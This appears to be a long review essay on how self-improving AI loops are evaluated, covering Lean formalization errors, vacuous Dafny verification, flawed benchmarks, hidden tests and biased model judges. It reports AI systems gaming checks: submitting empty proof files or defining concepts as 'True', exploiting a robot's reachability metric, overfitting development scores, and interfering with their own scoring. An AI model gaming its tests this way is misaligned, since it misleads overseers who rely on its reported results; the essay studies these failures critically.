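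Some errors depended on details of Mathlib. One theorem says that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the translated conditions but does not contain the identity. A reader who didn't know this convention could easily have approved the translation.

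Zhang and colleagues also let the model revise its translations using Lean's error messages. Compared with GPT-5.2 working without tools, this raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203 and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. But the number of well-formed translations the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76, or from 17 to 37 percent of the total. The checker's feedback was very useful, but much of the apparent gain came from translations that probably didn't mean the same thing as the original statements.

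Newer models seem to do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of about 95 percent of the theorems. A judge rejected 54 of these translations, but two models that reviewed the rejections attributed only 4 to translation errors and most to the judge or the textbook. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the textbooks were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The results are encouraging for familiar mathematics but are weaker evidence about new definitions.

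A process that checks only whether a file passes can fail in much cruder ways. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system whose first five formalizations were empty files, which Lean accepts. After its developers added a check for this, the system defined a mathematical concept simply as "True". After they blocked that too, it gave a correct definition but left out the theorem.

Similar problems affect software. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against conditions attached to it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing Dafny programs. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs stated no condition on the result. For these programs, verification established little more than that the code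 was well-formed and would terminate. The method did not ask for such conditions, so the researchers blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each program to refer to a separately written specification, but 11.5 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8 percent did on another. They treat these failures as only a rough indication of how often a specification missed the real requirement, because a correct program could also fail a test for other reasons, such as running too slowly.

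A specification can also copy a program's mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines cases in which faulty code passed a model-written specification. In 82 percent of GPT-5.5's cases, the faulty code had misled the model, and in the rest the specification was too weak. The misled model had evidently taken part of the requirement from the program, much as Zhou's judge took its solution from the answer it was grading. Having the model write the specification before it sees the code might help, for the same reason that it helps a judge to commit to an answer first.

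### Machine proofs of statements that people understand

The strongest evidence combines a statement that people have examined with a proof that a kernel has checked. In December 2026, Anthropic released a Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

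*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, first expanded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Counterexamples on Banach spaces, a broader class, have been known since the 1980s, so a small error in the statement could have made the result much less interesting. The audit then rebuilt the proof and ran it through three proof-checking kernels. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other formal components, but the only axioms it uses are the three standard ones.

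Go Check Yourself also tested the claim with the word "closed" removed. The altered claim is false because every operator on these spaces maps some non-closed subspace into itself, such as the one spanned by a single vector and its repeated images. The original proof no longer passed, and a separate formal proof showed that the altered claim was wrong. This control is useful because it shows that the formal statement includes the condition and that the condition has the effect it should.

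On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a Claude model's proof that VP ≠ VNP. The permanent of a matrix is the sum of the same products as the determinant, without the minus signs. The theorem implies that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The proof passed Lean and a second, independently written checker. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic warned in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and that Lean could not verify that the formal statements matched the 70-page paper. Readers can trust the proof without following all 70 pages, but somebody has to confirm that the formal definitions of these computations are the usual ones.

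This work can be considerable when the definitions are long. The company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labor in its project went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. It adds that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, recommends "challenge files" that fix the target theorem in advance. These prevent a prover from quietly changing the target, but Rute points out that the target itself may be wrong.

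A checked theorem also does not show that the accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factored the polynomial incorrectly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so checking it did not expose the error in the written proof.

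Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. In one estimate, the paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives where the Lean version needs five. They claim only that Lean has not verified that part of the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. A self-improvement loop that trains a model on its written proofs whenever their Lean translations pass could therefore reward faulty reasoning.

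### No perfect test for improvements

A loop could in principle apply the same standard to itself by accepting a change only if a test certifies it as an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no computable test can accept all improvements and nothing else. Their Theorem 1 uses a very simple score for a program p:

J(p) = 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0; otherwise J(p) = 0

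A program q is a strict improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). A test V looks at p and q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects. V is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The proof constructs a program on which any such test fails:

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. A standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
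3. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

V always halts, so one of the last two cases must occur. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and gives some programs a higher value than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. They also show that randomness doesn't help, because if a test always halts and errs at most a third of the time, a program can run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. q still exists when the test is hidden, though it is harder to construct.

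The theorem rules out a test that accepts every improvement and rejects every harmful change. It still allows a sound test, which rejects q and so misses an improvement but lets nothing harmful through. The paper therefore overstates the result when it presents it as a formal version of the claim that evaluator hacking is unavoidable once the proposer can predict the evaluator.

A test that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code, is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every change the test would ever accept. No program can list all real improvements, because that list could be used to list every program that never outputs 1, which is known to be impossible. If the test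 missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the test's list and so list all real improvements, which is impossible.

With this particular score, a case is missed only when there is no proof that the current program, p, runs forever. If q outputs 1, or if p halts with another output, a record of the run proves it, assuming the proof system can verify ordinary computations. With a score that covers every possible input, the improvement in q may itself be true but unprovable.

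Practical loops usually avoid these problems by setting a time limit. A test can then run every candidate in a finite batch and find an improvement whenever the batch contains one. The program q can't exploit this test, because it would have to run the entire test within the time allowed for one candidate. However, the test measures only what a program can do within the limit, and Moser and colleagues show how far this can differ from what it can do without one. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but none of them in time. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

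### Why better performance at real work is seldom provable

Some improvements to AI systems are provable. One can prove that a new routine for multiplying matrices always gives the same result as the old one with fewer multiplications, because "same result" and "fewer multiplications" have exact definitions. One can also prove that a program passes 500 particular tests by running them, although this proves nothing about other tasks.

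Proving that a new agent handles customers' requests better would require a formal definition of a good response and a formal description of what customers will request and how they will react. Moser and colleagues extend their time-limited test to agents that interact with an environment, but only if the possible actions and observations are finite in number and every probability and reward is computable. A simple board game can satisfy these conditions. For customer service, a developer could at most prove that the new agent is better if customers behave as some model predicts, and would still need evidence that they do.

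Yin likewise holds that a check can guarantee nothing was missed only for properties that one can specify formally, not for open-world questions such as medical diagnosis. The most common changes in self-improvement loops, such as a revised prompt or another round of training, are meant to improve performance on open-world tasks. The usual evidence that they work is the system's results on a sample of those tasks.

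## What test suites and benchmarks do and do not establish

Tests usually determine a software task's result by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring each. Many loops take their development signal, the score they use to choose among changes, from tests or benchmarks because a computer can apply them thousands of times without using a model to grade the results.

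### What running the code adds

Gozel's judge praised a faulty line in a function that merges overlapping intervals. A wrong version of such a function might always use the end of the second interval as the end of the merged one. Given 1–5 and 3–8, it correctly returns 1–8. Given 1–10 and 2–3, it returns 1–3 and loses most of the first interval. A judge that reads the code may miss this error, especially if the code looks competent. A test with the second pair of intervals catches it every time, and anyone who doubts the result can run the program again.

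The faulty version would pass a test that used only the first pair. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore call a patch (a change to existing code) "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests, and "correct" only if it does what the software's users need. Passing the tests shows that a patch is correct only if the tests cover the relevant behavior, the expected outputs are right, and the test program really ran the tests. Counting the lines that the tests execute isn't enough to show correctness, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

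If tests are drawn at random from the inputs that matter, a program that fails on a fraction q of those inputs passes n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes 100 tests 37 percent of the time and 300 tests about 5 percent of the time, so 300 straight passes are fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 1 percent. But most tests are not random draws, because people mostly write them for cases they have thought of. Also, a loop that tries 100 programs that each fail on 1 percent of inputs will find about 37 that pass all of 100 random tests.

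In an analysis of automatic program repair by Long and Rinard, which Wu and colleagues describe, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the search accepted an early passing patch, letting it consider more possible patches led to fewer correct repairs. Qi and colleagues reran patches from early repair systems and found that some did not pass the tests as intended, partly because the test programs had checked a weak substitute for the output.

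### Hidden, partial and self-written tests

If a system can see all the tests while it works, a perfect score shows only that it can handle those cases. It might have solved the general problem or stored the expected outputs. Wu and colleagues discuss another repair experiment, in which Smith and colleagues compared how patches performed on the tests that guided the repair and on independently written tests. They found overfitting in both automatic repairs and patches written by novice programmers.

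Developers often show the system some of the tests and hold back the rest. The difference between the two pass rates estimates how far the system has fitted its work to the visible tests. In Gozel's experiment, hidden tests showed that nearly all candidates in some runs were wrong despite high scores. The hidden tests stop being an audit if their results influence which candidate survives, because even scores alone leak information when a loop reuses a benchmark.

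For a final assessment, the tests and their results have to stay hidden from the loop until it has chosen its final version. Even then, the model may have seen the original fixes in training, because many benchmarks take their tasks from public code repositories.

Tests that the system writes itself can repeat its misunderstanding of the task. Suppose the instructions say to merge "overlapping" intervals, and the system wrongly assumes that 1–3 and 3–5 do not overlap because they share only an endpoint. It will write a program that keeps them separate and a test that checks that they stay separate, and the test will pass. More tests based on the same assumption won't reveal the mistake.

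A system that writes its own test for a reported bug can check that the test fails on the original code. A failure shows that the test detects something, though perhaps not the reported bug. Benchmarks for test-writing also require the test to pass once the developers' fix is applied, but a system still looking for a fix cannot check that.

Self-written tests can also be too weak or too strict. In one *Veritas* task, which was to locate damage on a plate, a model-written checker examined only the program's interface and accepted a placeholder that always returned the center of the plate. Excessive strictness is the more common fault. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers that the *Veritas* system generated accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions, so a loop that relied on them would discard much of its correct work.

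### Patches that pass but are wrong or unwelcome

The best-studied coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from open-source projects. A system receives a problem description and a copy of the code, and writes a patch. Official scoring runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took three tools' patches that had passed official scoring and ran all of the developers' tests on them. On average, 7.8 percent of these patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed, which lowered the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points.

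This is a minimum, because the developers' tests don't cover everything either. An auditor can look for further errors by running a patch and the developers' fix on the same new inputs and comparing the results. But a difference isn't always a mistake, since a problem may have several acceptable solutions. *Veritas* cites a separate audit that counted tasks instead of patches and found that 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches.

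Passing the tests also does not show that a patch is useful to a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means adopting it.) Of these patches, 265 had passed the official tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68 percent of them, so METR divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness.

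After this adjustment, maintainers would still have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but a rejection does not always mean the code was wrong. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were refused for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. METR attributes the gap partly to this difference and does not consider the gap a fixed limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the figures may not describe current systems.

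Tests can also reject correct work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a team of engineers, with five reviewers per task, judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct work because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little, which was the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4 percent according to the engineers.

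Even by the lower count, 27.4 percent of the tasks were broken, so a system that passed 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. Some of these tasks may have had tests too weak to catch a mistake, and on others the system may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. OpenAI had promoted the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew its recommendation.

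These audits found tests that reject correct work, which hides real progress from a loop's developer, and tests that accept wrong work, which the loop can exploit. The 7.8 percent figure comes from ordinary coding tools, and a loop that kept every passing patch over many rounds could end up with a larger share of wrong ones.

### Gains that shrink on other benchmarks

Researchers have reported both the score that guided the loop and results on other benchmarks for several loops, including the Mendel Gödel Machine mentioned earlier. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the coding agent's language model fixed and guided changes to the agent with 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with HGM, an earlier method that learns from one failed attempt at a time.

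In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) used 120 legal tasks in a loop that revised an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and code around its model). They ran the loop with and without rules designed to prevent overfitting. The loop in *The Trinity* (2026) improves agents that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) over three rounds, with new training questions aimed at its past errors.

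| Loop | Score that guided it | Outside benchmark | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 50.8 → 93.2 | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| | | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 → 55.0 |
| HGM | 50.8 → 77.9 | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 → 13.3 |
| | | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 → 43.3 |
| RRSI without its rules | 89.4 → 92.8 | Three sets of office tasks | 39.7 → 40.3 |
| RRSI with its rules | 89.4 → 90.5 | The same three sets | 39.7 → 43.6 |
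| The Trinity | 39.1 → 73.2 | 16 unseen benchmarks | 42.1 → 64.1 |
| ECG-RSI | Errors: 39.6 → 21.3 | Seven benchmarks | 30.2 → 46.6 |

A smaller gain on an outside benchmark does not prove overfitting, because a point on one benchmark is not equivalent to a point on another. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent, run with a stronger model than the original, passed 96.9 percent of the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks. Most of those tasks had not guided its changes, so it had evidently not just memorized the 60 that did. Its improvements helped less on the outside benchmarks, which require changes to large existing codebases.

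The outside gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points are uncertain. The percentages are consistent with samples of 60 tasks each, which would make the gains six and eight tasks and HGM's loss of 3.4 points only two. Still, HGM gained 27 points on Polyglot and almost nothing elsewhere. In both cases the agents could not see the private tests, but the search used the scores to decide which agents to develop further.

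RRSI provides clearer evidence of overfitting because only the rules varied between versions of the loop. The rules limit how many edits a proposal can combine, reject edits that refer to particular tasks, and require extra computation to bring a matching gain. Xia and colleagues tested one version with all the rules, one with none, and two with some of them. The ranking by outside score was exactly the reverse of the ranking by guiding score. Without the rules, the agent also used 3.8 million tokens per attempt, up from 1.6 million before the loop began.

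The version without rules did improve on 40 new legal tasks, from 86.9 to 88.9, nearly as much as the version with all the rules. It seems to have adapted to legal work, or to how the benchmark scores legal work, more than to the 120 particular tasks. A model judge scored these tasks, so the result applies to benchmarks in general and not to test suites. When unit tests supplied the guiding score, the version with all the rules, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 14.1 points on the benchmark that guided it and 2.2 on another coding benchmark.

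Large gains on training benchmarks can carry over to unseen ones. The Trinity's scores rose by 34.1 points on its training benchmarks and 22.0 points on unseen benchmarks. Most of the improvement came in the first round. After that, scores rose by another 9.4 points on the training benchmarks and 6.4 on the unseen ones, so about two-thirds of the gain still carried over.

ECG-RSI also improved substantially on outside benchmarks, but most of the improvement came early. Chen and colleagues' census lists successive gains of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points. In the last round, three of the seven benchmarks got worse. The loop followed good practice by using separate questions for diagnosing errors and for choosing between versions, but neither set could show whether the latest gains extended to other hospitals' recordings or other types of question.

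The census identified 24 studies out of 114 in which gains on the development signal carried over only partly or not at all. This proportion is not a failure rate, because in six of the 24 the problem affected a comparison method or a discarded version, not the system the study proposed. Also, of the 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving, 64 did not report their scores in a way that would have revealed such a problem.

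### A robot that passed its tests but not its task

A loop can also keep accepting changes while results outside its own acceptance tests stay at zero. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran a 123-round loop in which coding agents improved the skills of a simulated kitchen robot. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The loop accepted a change only if it fixed a recorded failure and then did well against the old version on new scenes and on a held-out task. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

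Part of the explanation is that the tests examined single skills, whereas the task took about fifteen steps in a row. If one step becomes more reliable and the others stay the same, then

gain in task success = (chance of reaching the step) × (gain at that step) × (chance of completing the rest)

If each of fifteen steps works 80 percent of the time, the whole task works 3.5 percent of the time. Making the last step perfect raises this to only 4.4 percent. In the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes and failed to grasp the object in the fourth. An improved grasp won its comparisons on new scenes, but the robot completed no task of any kind in the next five rounds.

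Some tests also measured the wrong thing. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object was exactly on the sphere's surface, where the arm often could not grasp it. About two dozen changes were accepted based on replays that the agent had already seen. When Wang reran the comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

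Even completing a task did not always show that the robot's skills had worked. On a simpler task, putting an object in the sink, most successes happened because the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell in. Humans made 113 repairs to the tests and surrounding software, about two for each change the loop accepted. Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. That is plausible because better feedback often led to progress, but this was one long run without a control.

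### A-Evolve-Training and the misleading development score

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop mentioned earlier, which trained a 30-billion-parameter model, detected such a divergence. Its AI agents were preparing the model for a logical puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the training data and methods, while an eighth ran the unchanged baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance. Another agent then collected their results, looked up the competition's public leaderboard, and wrote a report that guided the next round.

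| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores rose together until the third round. Then the agents found ways to raise the model's score on equations, its weakest subject, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82 on the development questions. The development score jumped, but the leaderboard score barely moved. In another trial, the agents gave equations less weight in training, and the model got worse at them on the development questions, again with no effect on the leaderboard score.

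These two trials suggested that equations were not what limited the model's performance in the competition. For the fourth round, the loop switched from seeking higher development scores to seeking changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. It rebalanced the subjects in the training data and changed how it chose between saved versions of the model. The development score fell by 0.04 and the leaderboard score rose by 0.01.

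Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery that went beyond ordinary optimization. The agents did find where the development score had become misleading, and they tested the explanation in both directions. But they were already under standing instructions, which they could not change, to treat the leaderboard score as authoritative and to monitor the difference between it and the development score.

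The loop checked the leaderboard after every round, so the leaderboard was also part of the development signal. The final score of 0.86, close to the best human entry's 0.87, is therefore not an independent audit, although the paper calls it a held-out score. Picking the best of several entries could account for some or all of the last improvement, which was only 0.01. An independent audit would need puzzles whose results had never reached the agents. Shi and colleagues have not repeated the campaign.

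### What a hidden, full and stable suite can support

Test evidence is strongest when the suite stays hidden until the loop has finished, tests existing behavior as well as the new task, and gives the same verdict when rerun on the same program. The suite and its software environment must also stay the same for every version under comparison. Otherwise a higher score may reflect easier tests or a longer time limit. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping each test's result so that skipped or crashed tests don't count as passes. AI systems have interfered with their own scoring, so the system being graded must not be able to alter the grader.

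Such a suite can show that a new version passes more tasks of the kind the suite samples and has not broken the existing behavior the suite checks. For example, if an old and a new version disagree on 50 of 500 tasks and the new one wins 35 of them, it gains 4 points. By the coin test described earlier for REUSE, the chance of winning at least 35 of the 50 would be about 0.3 percent if each version were equally likely to win. If the 500 tasks are a fair sample of a larger population, the new version is very probably better, as measured by the tests, on that population.

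Whether a higher-scoring version also produces more correct work depends on how many wrong solutions pass the tests. If the old version scores 60 percent and the new one 64 percent, and 7.8 percent of each version's passing solutions are wrong, the true rates are about 55.3 and 59.0 percent, so most of the gain is real. But if the loop has learned to satisfy weak tests and 14 percent of the new version's passing solutions are wrong, its true rate is about 55.0 percent and the gain disappears. An imperfect suite can therefore rank two versions correctly if the share of passing solutions that are wrong stays roughly constant. Experts can check this by reviewing a random sample of passing solutions from each version.

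The suite cannot show that maintainers would accept the new version's patches, or that its gains extend to kinds of work the tasks leave out. It also cannot show that the system has become better at improving itself. Testing for that requires comparing earlier and later versions of its improver, the part of the loop that proposes changes, from the same starting point.

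## Model judges, human reviewers and a system's own report

No test suite can fully grade a research paper, medical advice or an informal proof, so developers whose systems produce such work have to rely on the verdict of a model or a person, or on the system's own account of what it did. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 25 of the 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving dealt at least partly with open-ended work. Of those 25, only one relied on human raters alone for its audit, four relied on a model from another family, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five reported no audit beyond the development tasks.

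### How an audit inherits a judge's bias

Fresh tasks protect an audit from the winner's curse, but not from a grader that makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let u be a system's true quality and b the amount by which the development judge overrates it because of some consistent preference, for example for long or plausible answers. Leaving out random error,

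development score = u + b

audit score = u + λb

The coefficient λ is the fraction of the judge's bias that the audit's grader shares. It is 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to that bias and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. Subtracting the starting system's audit score from the final system's gives

measured gain − true gain = λ × (rise in b)

Suppose a loop really improves a system by 3 points and also raises the judge's bias by 10 points. The development score rises by 13 points. If λ = 0.6, the audit shows a gain of 9 points, of which 6 are false. Bias that stays constant doesn't affect either gain, because it shifts the scores before and after the loop equally.

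The two scores alone don't determine λ. A rise of 13 points in development and 9 in the audit would also fit a λ of 0 and a true gain of 9 points, or a λ of 0.8 and a true loss of 7. Telling these cases apart requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as an executable check, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labeled examples. Open-ended work often lacks such a reference, which is usually why the developer used a model judge.

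A judge from another company may not be independent, because λ depends on the errors two graders share, not on who built the graders. Google's Gemma-3-12B had a λ of about 0.6 with the development judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, estimated from how many more wrong answers each accepted after Zhou's self-play. The same model can also share less of its own bias under a different prompt or on a different task. The formula assumes a single bias shared in a fixed proportion, but real graders may share some biases and not others, so a λ measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

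### Self-preference

Shared errors are most likely when a model grades its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this with requirements that a program can check. Judges could be more than 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a requirement if they had written it. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20 percent of other models' failures might pass 30 percent of its own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

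*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that all eight models it tested ranked their own answers more favorably than outside judges ranked the same answers. The models also favored answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Seven of the eight still did so without written criteria. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 percent, so hiding authorship seems to offer little protection.

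Some apparent self-preference is good judgment. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 seemed to favor its own selections more than any other judge did, but nearly every other judge also ranked those selections among the best. No positive self-preference remained after the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that could barely tell good work from bad. The medical study largely avoids this confusion of quality with bias because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. The study of checkable requirements also avoids it, because a program had established that the answers were wrong.

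A model could produce these results without recognizing its own work, because it may repeat a misunderstanding when it grades, as it can when it writes its own tests. The cause doesn't matter for an audit. A constant self-preference would cancel out when one judge compares two versions of the same system, but it would distort a comparison with another company's system. Self-preference would also inflate the measured gain if training moved the system's work closer to what the judge prefers.

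### Improving the evaluator along with the system

A fixed evaluator has its own drawbacks. The system it grades may reach the maximum score, learn to exploit the evaluator's errors, or produce work too advanced for the evaluator to assess. Paper writing may have no benchmark, but there are records of how people have judged papers. A developer can use these records to train or select better evaluators while the system improves.

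Changing the evaluator also changes the meaning of the score. If a judge that passes 60 percent of a system's work is replaced by one that passes 70 percent of the same work, the score rises by ten points although the system hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues call this criterion drift, and their remedy is a fixed outside reference that every new evaluator has to satisfy before it takes over. In 14 of the 90 studies in their census, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no such reference.

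In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system that has such a reference and searches over versions of an agent's code.

1. The search runs in periods. During each period, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents that need a learned evaluator.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
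3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on those examples is higher than the current one's.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades saved work with the new one as needed.

If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy on the reference set is within η of the true value, a new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate on that set than the one it replaces. Erasing the old scores also prevents the search from comparing an agent graded by a lenient evaluator with one graded by a strict evaluator.

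Some evidence suggests that an evolving code reviewer helps even where tests exist. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent from a search that used both passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for a search with fixed evaluators. Tests determined both results, so the comparison does not share the reviewer's bias. However, the percentages are consistent with as few as 28 tasks, in which case the difference is two tasks. On Polyglot, the lead was 71.7 to 69.9 percent, at a lower search cost.

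The results for mathematical proofs depend more on the grader. A panel of three graders, one of which the system itself had evolved, gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and IMO25, a hand-engineered prover, 4.07. Without the system's own grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the lead came entirely from that grader. If the three graders counted equally, the system's grader must have given the evolved prover about 4.9 and IMO25 about 4.05. The standard errors are about 0.4, so even the original lead could be due to chance.

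The system's own grader may still have been right, since it was the most accurate of those tested on a set of human-graded proofs. But those proofs didn't come from a prover that had evolved to satisfy this grader. As Chen and colleagues note in the census, a fixed reference makes successive evaluators comparable, but not the outputs they grade. Detecting a rise in bias would require people to grade the latest proofs.

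Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write research papers. Four reviewer models accepted an average of 40.5 percent of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8 percent for the writer from the search with fixed evaluators. The best writer still leads, 43.7 to 25.7 percent, when the system's own reviewer is excluded. But the individual reviewers accepted anywhere from 5 to 86 percent of the best writer's papers, so the average is weak evidence of how many were good, and no human reviewer saw them.

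One of the reviewers had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier ones had accepted. The search then produced a reviewer that accepted about 30 percent of both kinds and agreed with 80 percent of the human decisions in its reference set. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, which nobody had established. The reward also did not depend on whether a paper deserved to be rejected.

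### One model in every role

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop in which one model does all the work and all the grading. In its method, MASS, copies of Qwen3.6-27B work as a team on research tasks, and the same model compares the results and revises how the team is organized. The model then trains on the records of the attempts it ranked highest, and the improved model repeats the whole process. Two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, assessed the result without influencing the loop. This table compares the model before training and after two cycles.

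| Evaluation | Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three held-out research tasks, wins against the original model | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 69.9% |
| MLR-Bench (research papers), out of 10 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects), share of checklist met | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | Running the program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
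| DSBench (prediction), where 1 is the best human result | Hidden answers | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hidden tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The clearest gains are in scores given by model judges. Where programs or hidden answers determined the score, two results rose slightly and two fell slightly. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because the loop trained on research tasks and its gains may not extend to fixing software. However, GPT-5.5 both wrote the held-out research tasks and judged the answers, and there were only three tasks.

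Part of the improvement on the public research benchmarks came from the model finishing more often. On MLR-Bench, it delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts, up from 31, and a missing paper scored zero. The average score of the papers it delivered fell from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench shows the same pattern. Finishing more often is a real gain, but these figures are no evidence that the papers got better. The later averages may include harder tasks that the original model never completed.

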